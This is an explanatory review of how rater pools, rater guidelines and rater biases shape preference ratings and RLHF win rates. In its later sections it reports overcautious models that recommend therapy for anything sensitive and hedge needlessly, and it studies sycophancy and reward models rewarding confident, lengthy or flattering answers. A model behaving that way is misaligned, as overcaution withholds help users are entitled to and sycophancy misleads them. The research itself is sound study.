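An earlier study using the same five qualities found far better agreement. The average of five readers' judgments scored about 0.60 on a standard reliability measure, compared with 0.27 in the new study. The earlier stories included work by people and by much weaker models, so they differed more in quality. Readers with different tastes can usually agree that an incoherent story is worse than a coherent one, but their judgments depend more on taste when both stories are competent.

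### Experts and crowd workers

If raters differ in what they value, hiring a different group might change which model wins. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested this with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons among six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. Jha found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the items, although the dataset's creators had assumed that raters within each group did not vary.

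That much disagreement makes it hard to say what the experts thought as a group, because two raters who differ have no majority. The main analysis therefore used only the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts and crowd workers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items, counting a tie as a verdict, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

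A second dataset, the MT-Bench set of test conversations, gave similar results. The benchmark's creators and recruited experts had judged some of the same items. On the 246 items where each group had a clear verdict, the groups differed on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

Jha regards 9.2% as a lower limit, since items on which people agree within their group are probably easier. The figure for all 10,461 comparisons depends on how one treats disagreements between two raters in a group. Counting every disagreement as a tie gives 2.5%, because a tie can't count as a reversal. Choosing the first answer in every such case gives 29.8%, but many of those reversals come from the rule itself.

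The result shows that a different set of raters would often have given a different verdict. It is weaker evidence that expertise was the reason, because two pairs of raters from the same population would sometimes reach opposite verdicts too. In the earlier example, two raters both choose the better answer 70.6% of the time and both choose the worse one 2.6% of the time. If two such pairs each reach a unanimous verdict, the verdicts will be opposite about 7% of the time, which is not far below 9.2%. Comparing two pairs of crowd workers would show how much of the difference is due to expertise, but MultiPref has only one such pair per item.

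Despite the disagreement on individual items, experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in exactly the same order, and so did the two groups in MT-Bench. Jha measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Six models form 15 pairs, so identical rankings give a Kendall's tau of 1 and a single swap between neighbors gives 13/15, or about 0.87. Four of the five rules for handling split verdicts left the MultiPref ranking unchanged. The fifth, a hypothetical rule, interacted badly with the raters' general tendency to choose the second answer.

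The ranking stayed the same because reversals in both directions mostly canceled out and some of the models were far apart. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two adjacent models swap places only if their win rates shift relative to each other by more than the gap between them. Jha estimated that these relative shifts have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping. The closest pair, 0.8 points apart, did not swap, although it had a 38% chance of doing so.

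Longer rankings usually have smaller gaps. Jha spread different numbers of models evenly over the same range of win rates and estimated how often a change of raters would move at least one of them:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbors | Chance that at least one moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

As a check, Jha repeatedly resampled the real items, and the six-model ranking changed in 28% of the samples, the same as the estimate. But the estimate assumes gaps of 4 points, and four of the five real gaps were under 3. With the real gaps, the same method gives at least a 60% chance that the ranking changes, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They also assume that each model's shift is independent of the others. Still, when win rates move by a couple of points and neighbors are one point apart, some neighbors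 will almost certainly trade places.

A change of raters that moves the result by two or three points makes no practical difference to InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3, but it could change which model wins when two current models are at 51% and 49%.

The canceling doesn't help anyone who uses individual verdicts. A reward model learns from one comparison at a time, so a different group of raters would give it different training data even if the overall ranking stayed the same. Jha expects this to affect training but did not test it. In the experiments, three model judges agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts.

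### Age, country and values

The largest recent comparison of population groups, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found that age mattered most. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain tested 28 models. Participants chose a topic, talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, and picked the better one or called a tie. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits research participants and therefore has a commercial interest in careful sampling.

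The researchers estimated a general skill level for each model, plus adjustments for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. Because one person belongs to several groups, they used all the votes together to estimate which characteristic best explained a difference. They then weighted the groups to match census data.

On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, ranked first among older people in both countries.

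Some of that movement is noise. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny difference in votes could move one several places. But each group had a similar number of comparisons, roughly 1,800 to 2,600, and noise alone would not obviously make age matter twice as much as ethnicity. Differences in topic are harder to exclude, because people chose their own, and older and younger participants may have asked for different things. A model could then rank lower among older people because it is worse at what they ask about, even if everyone would judge the same answer alike.

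Participants aged 55 and over also called ties more often than the youngest group (12.5% versus 9.7%). The question asked mattered far more than age. Participants called a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner but 65% of the time when comparing trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely bring out differences in these areas.

If age does matter, developers have relied on unrepresentative groups of raters. Of the 21 raters who answered Stiennon and colleagues' demographic survey, two-thirds were under 40 and none was 60 or older. About 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

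Smaller studies have found weaker effects. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, participants from Australia and Britain tended to favor DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favored OpenAI's o3. The ranking did not change significantly with participants' age or gender. The gap in strength between the best and worst models was usually below 0.3, which corresponds to a win rate of at most about 57%, so a modest national difference was enough to change the order.

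*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found no statistically significant effect of location, language or experience on whether people preferred an original answer or a version revised to reduce its risks. With only 57 participants, the study is weak evidence that these factors have no effect. Native speakers of South Asian languages were an estimated 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer the revised answers, which would matter if real, but the sample was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

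National averages can also hide large differences within a country. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, each with four possible answers. For most requests, three answers differed in the values they expressed, and the fourth was a model's default answer. In the researchers' example, a user who tells a chatbot about a loss might want a reply that draws on religious faith, while another might want secular comfort.

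The analysis placed people on two scales from earlier international research. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on individual autonomy. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share were clearly toward each end, so raters from the same country can't be assumed to share one standard. The study was designed to bring out differences in values, so it doesn't show how often they decide a choice between two ordinary answers.

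The 21 language models in the study varied much less than the people. Their English answers leaned almost entirely toward secular values and individual autonomy, and matched only 41% of participants' preferences. Developers usually collect preferences on answers sampled from such a model. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to each request this way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%.

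A rater who would have preferred a religious answer can't choose one if no model has written it. Two raters with very different values may then pick the same secular answer because it is clearer, and their choices will count as a shared preference in the agreement rate. Recruiting more raters from more countries would not fix this unless the answers also varied.

PRISM, a well-known attempt to collect preferences from a wide range of people, has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues count 27,172 comparisons in it, from 1,500 people who chose among answers sampled from 21 models. Training on those answers did not reliably teach models any of the values they tested. PRISM also can't show how often people agree, because participants had separate conversations and no two judged the same answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore built their own dataset, Community Alignment, with answers written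 to differ in values and at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts.

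## How much do the rater guidelines decide the result?

Rater guidelines can change which of two answers raters prefer, especially when one is more useful and the other more accurate. Their effect on overall win rates is less certain, because few researchers have had people judge the same assistant answers under different guidelines. Most of the evidence comes from projects whose guidelines left something out or changed partway through.

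### Raters who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters working through Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and chose the best.

The guidelines for Reddit posts were a few lines long. By these guidelines, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. The guidelines didn't mention copying. After training on 60,000 rater choices, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% of the time on news.

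One explanation is that the raters followed their instructions. A sentence copied from the source is usually true, and Ziegler and colleagues judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. The other explanation is that some raters took a shortcut, since checking whether a sentence appears in the post is much faster than checking a paraphrase. The researchers doubted that accuracy alone could explain such a strong preference for copied summaries over human-written ones, and concluded that the raters were judging something other than the quality the model was meant to learn.

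On Reddit posts, a researcher and a rater chose the same summary only 38% of the time (±5 points), when guessing would give 25%. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time (±5), and two raters 46% (±2). The raters may have shared a standard of their own, though the margins of error leave some doubt. If they had been applying the researchers' standard carelessly, they should have agreed with the more careful researchers at least as often as with each other.

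Ordinary quality control could easily miss a preference for copying among raters. Scale AI tested its freelancers on comparisons where several trusted raters had agreed, and removed those who did badly. This catches people who click at random, but if the trusted raters also liked copying, it would remove the people who didn't.

In another task, one line of the guidelines had a large effect on what the model learned. Raters chose the most "positive and happy" continuation of a story and were told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. When a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the story's opening was innocent.

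### Closer management of raters

Stiennon and colleagues worked to keep raters' judgments close to their own. Their guidelines for comparing summaries of Reddit posts listed six qualities, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. For some training comparisons, new raters immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before seeing a post and comparing two summaries of it, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have hidden. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. They also monitored how often each rater agreed with them.

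The 77% agreement between these raters and the researchers isn't directly comparable with the 38% in the earlier project, because the raters were now choosing between two summaries instead of four. Correcting both for chance, on the assumption that every option was equally likely, gives:

| Who agreed | 2019, four summaries | 2020, two summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher and rater | 0.17 | 0.54 |
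| Two researchers | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The researchers agreed with each other about as often as before, but the raters agreed with the researchers much more often. This improvement can't be attributed to the guidelines alone, because the team also selected its raters, used better models and collected judgments in large batches that were easier to check.

Raters in the two studies also judged copying differently. Ziegler and colleagues' raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, but in Stiennon and colleagues' evaluations, this kind of simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts. The comparison isn't controlled, because Stiennon and colleagues had filtered out many of the worst human summaries.

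In both projects, raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human-written summary, and they seem to have had good reasons. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 of these judgments, and in 20 of them raters had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher. In 13 of those 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. So the 2019 raters may have been less mistaken about news than about Reddit.

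Even detailed guidelines did not settle every comparison. In one Reddit post, a bride-to-be feared that shopping for a dress without her own mother would make her cry and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary covered more of her situation but wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only the fear of crying and giving offense. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second. The guidelines ranked essence above accuracy, which favors the first summary, but they set no hard rules for trading one quality against another.

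### InstructGPT's change of priorities

When producing InstructGPT's training data, raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was what the team really cared about. Using that order in training would have required deciding when the model should refuse a request. The team left that for later, partly because acceptable risk varies between applications and partly because a model that learns to refuse some requests may also refuse innocent ones.

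The final guidelines explained how to settle conflicts:

1. In most cases, rate the more truthful and harmless answer higher.
2. Make an exception if the other answer is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't high-stakes. Medical advice, legal advice, therapy and loan applications count as high-stakes.
3. If two answers are similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, rank lower the one more likely to harm the end user. If that isn't clear from the task, call a tie.
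4. In borderline cases, prefer the answer you would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

These rules are more specific than "choose the better answer", but "much" and "slightly" still leave a good deal to the rater.

Raters followed different priorities for the training data and for the evaluation in which InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85% of the time, so the model can't have won merely by fitting the guidelines behind its training data. But the team did not report having raters judge the same answers under both sets of priorities, so it is unknown how much the change affected the win rate.

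Training guidelines can also affect a model's behavior. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about uncertainty. They also wrote that the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. One would expect this after training that put helpfulness first, though the team didn't test the connection.

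### One pair of answers, two verdicts

Suppose a user asks why the leaves of a tomato plant are turning yellow. Answer A gives three likely causes, explains how to check for each, and claims without evidence that overwatering is to blame in 80% of cases. Answer B correctly names two common causes and suggests feeling whether the soil is wet.

| Guidelines | Better answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness first | A | It tells the user how to find the cause |
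| Truthfulness first, no exceptions | B | It makes no unsupported claim |
| InstructGPT's final guidelines | Probably A | The stakes are low, and A is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful |

If the question were about a child's fever, InstructGPT's final guidelines would favor B, because the exception doesn't cover medical advice.

Suppose two models answer 100 prompts. On 40 of them, the first model gives a fuller answer with an unsupported claim, and the second gives a shorter, accurate one. Each model wins half of the other 60. With the same answers, the first model's win rate is 70% if raters put helpfulness first and 30% if they always put truthfulness first. If they put truthfulness first but 15 of the 40 conflicts qualify for an exception like OpenAI's, its win rate is 45%.

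This reversal is so large because the two qualities conflict on 40% of the prompts. If they conflicted on only 4%, and the rest were split evenly, the win rate would move from 52% to 48%. A change of priorities can't move a win rate by more than the share of prompts on which the priorities conflict. New guidelines would have to reverse the verdict on at least 35% of prompts to bring InstructGPT's 85% win rate down to 50%. If two assistants are closely matched, reversing the verdict on a few percent of prompts could change the winner.

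### Leaving "helpful" to the raters

Anthropic gave its raters more freedom in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the company largely let crowd workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. They selected workers by reading samples of their conversations, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well.

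The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor compared with OpenAI's results. The looser guidelines may partly explain this, but the task was also harder to standardize because workers wrote their own side of each conversation. Those who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores.

Anthropic gave workers firm guidance about honesty. It told them that "lying isn't helpful", and in its longer instructions it repeatedly warned them against rewarding invented facts, statistics and web addresses. In one example, it labelled quoting a flight price a terrible response because the assistant had no way of knowing the price. Even so, workers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. The researchers had not expected workers to check facts much, and a rule against false claims has little effect if raters don't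 check the claims.

The resulting reward model had a similar weakness. It scored a thorough but subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of not knowing. The example may overstate how often this happened in practice, because people wrote both answers and the reward model was trained only on answers written by models.

The question raters were asked also affected the result. For harmlessness, Anthropic had workers try to provoke bad behavior and then choose the more harmful of two replies. Models learned from these comparisons what to avoid, but not how to respond well to a harmful request. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers blamed this on too much training for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and thought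 their question had made the problem harder to fix. They planned to ask workers to choose the best reply instead.

The main argument for loose guidelines is that users judge responses without written rules, and a detailed definition of a tactful condolence note or a funny poem might only impose the researchers' taste. OpenAI's experience with hedging suggests that a rule that sounds sensible can also have side effects.

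Other people can read, criticize and reuse detailed guidelines. Such guidelines can also rule out shortcuts such as rewarding copied sentences. They are most useful when an attractive answer may be false or harmful, because that is when a rater's first impression is least reliable.

### Testing the guidelines themselves

A proper test would give two randomly chosen groups of raters the same answers to judge and change only the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect ratings, but controlled tests with people judging assistant answers are still rare. In the closest studies, Bansal and colleagues compared scores with choices but used different raters for each, and Petrova and colleagues found that the number of ties varied with the question asked but didn't isolate the effect of the question's wording.

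Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test with human raters on a different kind of task. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, people compared short routes taken by a simulated vehicle. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. A person could judge a route by the points the vehicle had collected so far or by how good its decisions were, and these standards sometimes favor different routes.

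Training people to use a particular standard brought their choices close to it. Changing only the wording of the question also pushed choices toward the intended standard, but the effect was statistically significant only for some standards in some settings. The scoring rules, which set what was valuable in the task, stayed the same throughout, so the wording changed only how people expressed a preference. The researchers note that most assistant training compares single answers, where the standards they studied largely coincide. The experiment is good evidence that wording can alter human judgments, but it can't show how large the effect is for assistants.

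Raters may also judge differently depending on what they know about the task's purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people changed their judgments when they believed their answers would train an AI system. They sometimes went against their own view to teach the system a norm they favored.

Tests of wording, scales and order are more common with models as raters. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) had five models score texts and varied only the format, range or sign of the rating scale. About 20% of texts moved to a different category. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), three language models compared two business models, and swapping their order changed all three language models' results to some degree. Asking about several criteria together instead of separately also produced significant differences on many of them. *Refining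 and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) found that models labeled texts substantially better with full written guidelines than with a minimal instruction.

People may react differently, but similar effects are well known from surveys. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes framing effects, in which people's preferences change with how the options are described, even when the descriptions are essentially equivalent. It also describes a tendency to favor the first or last item in a series.

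The wording of rater guidelines probably matters most when a rater has no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites survey research in which people who were asked the same question months apart answered essentially at random, which suggests that many had no stable attitude to report. The paper argues that some preference ratings also lack a stable attitude behind them, especially on contested questions, but that ratings of answers that clearly differ in quality probably reflect stable preferences. If so, guidelines would have had little effect on many comparisons between InstructGPT and plain GPT-3, but would have more effect on a choice between two competent replies to a moral dilemma.

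A direct test of how much guidelines affect ratings of assistants would not need to be very large. If two groups of raters followed different guidelines and each gave about 1,570 independent judgments, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between win rates near 50%. InstructGPT's test set was more than large enough for such an experiment.

### What an evaluation has to disclose

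Readers can't interpret a win rate without knowing what the raters were trying to judge. At a minimum, a developer should publish:

- the full guidelines used for the evaluation, including examples, and any differences from those used to collect training data
- the exact question, the order of priorities and the rules for settling conflicts
- whether raters could call a tie, how the developer counted ties, and whether it dropped weak preferences, as Anthropic did in its training data
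- whether raters scored answers or chose between them, and how the order of answers was randomized
- which prompts raters skipped
- what raters learned outside the written guidelines, through feedback, chat messages or being told the purpose of the work

Anthropic sent some of its more advanced guidance to workers in a Slack message, and OpenAI's researchers settled difficult cases in a chat room. So another team could follow the published guidelines exactly and still apply a different standard.

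Small instructions can matter when they concern what a study measures. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) collected human judgments to study biases involving structure, jargon, length and sycophancy. Participants received instructions to pay close attention to both the content and the formatting of the answers, which may have led them to give more weight to structure than they otherwise would. The study doesn't test this, but readers can consider the possibility because the instructions are public.

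Rules about which prompts raters skip change which abilities the ratings cover. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has published guidelines that tell raters to flag prompts about the assistant itself, such as what license applies to its output, and prompts beyond its abilities, such as a request to open a file on its host computer. If an evaluation leaves out these prompts, an assistant that falsely claims to have opened the file will not have a lower win rate as a result.

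## Which qualities do raters reward too much or too little?

Raters tend to give too little weight to factual errors, largely because they miss them, and too much to confidence, length and, in some settings, agreement with the user. These biases are usually small in a single comparison, but training a model on the ratings can amplify them.

### Factual errors and a confident tone

Raters can penalize only the errors they notice, even when guidelines tell them to put truthfulness first. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well an overall score reflects specific errors. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from four models and human writers. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked each text for ten kinds of error, such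 as false facts, repetition, irrelevant material or a refusal of a reasonable request.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each kind of error cost:

$$\text{score} \approx b - \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i e_i$$

Here $b$ is the expected score of a text without errors, $e_i$ records whether raters marked error $i$, and $w_i$ is the penalty for that error. Lasso, the method used to estimate the penalties, sets those of weak predictors to zero. Refusals had the largest penalty. Factual errors and inconsistency (misstating something in the request) had much smaller ones. Four kinds of error had an estimated penalty of zero, but they were too rare for this to mean much.

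Raters may care about facts even though factual errors lowered their quality scores only a little. Those who scored quality may not have noticed the errors. The marks for factual errors were also less reliable than those for refusals, with chance-corrected agreement between raters of 0.64 and 0.94 respectively. Unreliable marks make the estimated effect of errors on quality scores smaller.

Raters' general impression of a text also affected their marks. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a text that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly called these texts irrelevant but also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt.

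In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked errors again, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. Leaving out refusals, they found factual errors in these shares of the texts:

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
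| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough because they divided 300 texts among five styles, about 60 each, and knew what they were testing. The order of their three figures could be wrong, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for these limitations to explain.

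Assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that confidence raised the scores. Answers generated with an instruction to be cautious scored worst, which is better evidence of an effect. However, that instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals.

Asking about accuracy separately did not solve the problem for Hosking and colleagues, even though they told the error raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Few raters can have checked much, because they earned £0.60 per pair of texts and typically more than £13 an hour. That implies they typically spent less than three minutes looking for several kinds of error in two texts.

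Separate questions did have one benefit, because the overall scores of raters who also marked errors tracked the errors more closely than the other group's did. A checklist can therefore lead raters to give accuracy more weight, but only for the errors they find.

Expert raters should notice more than crowd workers do. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practicing lawyers judged them. When the lawyers chose between two answers, they matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. When they scored separate criteria instead, they matched it 54.2% of the time and took more than twice as long. So scoring criteria separately can lose information that an expert's overall choice contains. The experiment didn't test whether lawyers catch false statements, and it had no crowd workers for comparison.

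### Length

Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study gave longer answers higher scores until repetition became a problem. Stiennon and colleagues, whose early results made preference ratings popular, estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between their 6.7-billion-parameter summarization models trained with and without human comparisons.

To make this estimate, they fitted a logistic regression to raters' choices. For models A and B, with answers of length $L_A$ and $L_B$, it has the form

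$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A preferred})}{P(\text{B preferred})} = (q_A - q_B) + c\,\ln\frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

The $q$ terms measure how strong each model is apart from length, and $c$ measures how much raters' choices depend on length. After fitting the regression, the researcher sets the two lengths equal, which removes the last term. If A wins 70% of comparisons, its answers are 20% longer, and $c$ is 2, the adjusted win rate is about 62%.

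In the real data, adjusting for length lowered the comparison-trained models' win rate against the Reddit posters' summaries by about five points. The effect was larger for news. The first three sentences of an article scored 6.23 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.54 for human-written summaries, but they were about 50% longer. At equal length, they would have scored an estimated 5.68, which would remove most of their lead.

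Adjusting for length can remove too much, because a longer answer may be better. The Reddit summaries all had to be short, so a few extra words could add a fact the reader needed. The models trained on comparisons improved most on coverage, as one would expect if they used the extra words well. The raw win rate includes any benefit that came with the extra length and the adjusted rate excludes it, so the fair figure is probably somewhere between them.

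*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that six model judges, grading against a checklist, gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with typical correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74. But when one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's, the two families' average scores were almost equal, at 0.868 and 0.875. Longer answers to a given question scored higher because they covered more of the checklist. Human raters without a checklist may be more easily swayed by length alone.

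Longer answers can also win without being safer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases in pairs and found that the winners were systematically longer. Preferred answers also tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria, for both short and long case descriptions.

Statistical adjustment works reasonably well for reporting a result, since readers can see both figures, and some public leaderboards now adjust for style in a similar way. It has worked less well inside reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that two earlier methods of weakening the link between length and reward made the reward model worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some newer reward models penalize length instead. It proposes that extra words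 shouldn't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one, which is a narrower standard than ignoring length altogether.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in comparisons by Anthropic's crowd workers. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 qualities, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and used a regression to predict the workers' choices from the labels.

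The regression predicted new choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won, but no single quality changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them can be appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. The study used a language model to assess whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The data were Anthropic's comparisons, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, the dataset with answers written to differ in values.

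| Source of the choices | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the answers differed in how much they agreed with the user, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was harmless, since it was often strongest where the user's claim was valid. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 among Anthropic's workers, while it trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

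Unlike Sharma and colleagues' regression, these figures don't adjust for the answers' other qualities, so raters may have preferred an agreeable answer because it was also clearer. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that raters everywhere reward flattery.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this idea. But Anthropic's workers also wrote their own prompts and showed a much smaller bias on the same kind of claim, perhaps because people paid to chat often voice opinions they don't hold.

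Having someone else judge the answers helps only if that person can recognize the error. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers 266 misconceptions, each with one answer that endorsed it and one that explained why it was wrong. The workers were judging answers to someone else's misconceptions and couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had used a reward model's scores to select the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts at each sycophantic answer.

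### How training enlarges a small bias

Suppose a user states a false belief. A model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in the other 80%. The answers are otherwise equally good, and raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55% of the time. Training can then enlarge the bias as follows:

1. The reward model learns to predict the raters' choices. A 55% preference corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$ in favor of agreement.
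2. At its theoretical optimum, reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is 1 divided by the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model.
3. The odds that the model agrees therefore grow by a factor of $e^{0.2\beta}$.

| Size of the penalty | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
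|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

Stiennon and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05 for their final models. Real training stops short of the optimum, and real answers differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't predict how a real model would behave. But it shows how a slight preference among raters can become the model's usual behavior. In about 54% of comparisons, raters would prefer the model that agrees 93% of the time to the original, so the change would appear as an improvement in a human evaluation.

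The same process can reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues proved that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on whether, among the answers the model already gives, those that agree with the user tend to get higher rewards. If corrections score higher, training makes agreement rarer. If the model almost never agrees with a user's false belief before training, there is little agreement to amplify.

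To measure how often reward models favor agreement with the user, researchers took factual questions in which the user either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

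Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that optimizing for preference ratings had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, its feedback on users' work became more biased, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the team used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, repetition of users' mistakes decreased. Some sycophancy was present before the reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be its only source.

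Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing this agreement, but they didn't train a model with it. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model could learn to imply agreement in ways the detector misses.

Length biases can grow in the same way. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines data in which preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight bias toward length.

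### Training too hard against a reward model

A reward model also makes mistakes of its own, and training can amplify those too. Stiennon and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger reward model on posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people weren't asking for advice. They added "What should I do?" to the posters' own summaries. The smaller model scored the version with the pointless question higher about 66% of the time, probably because good summaries of other posts often end with a request for advice. The larger model did so about 25% of the time.

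The reward models also undervalued brevity. When people improved a summary by making it longer, the larger reward model and human judges both preferred the new version about 89% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the new version 76% of the time and the reward model about two-thirds of the time.

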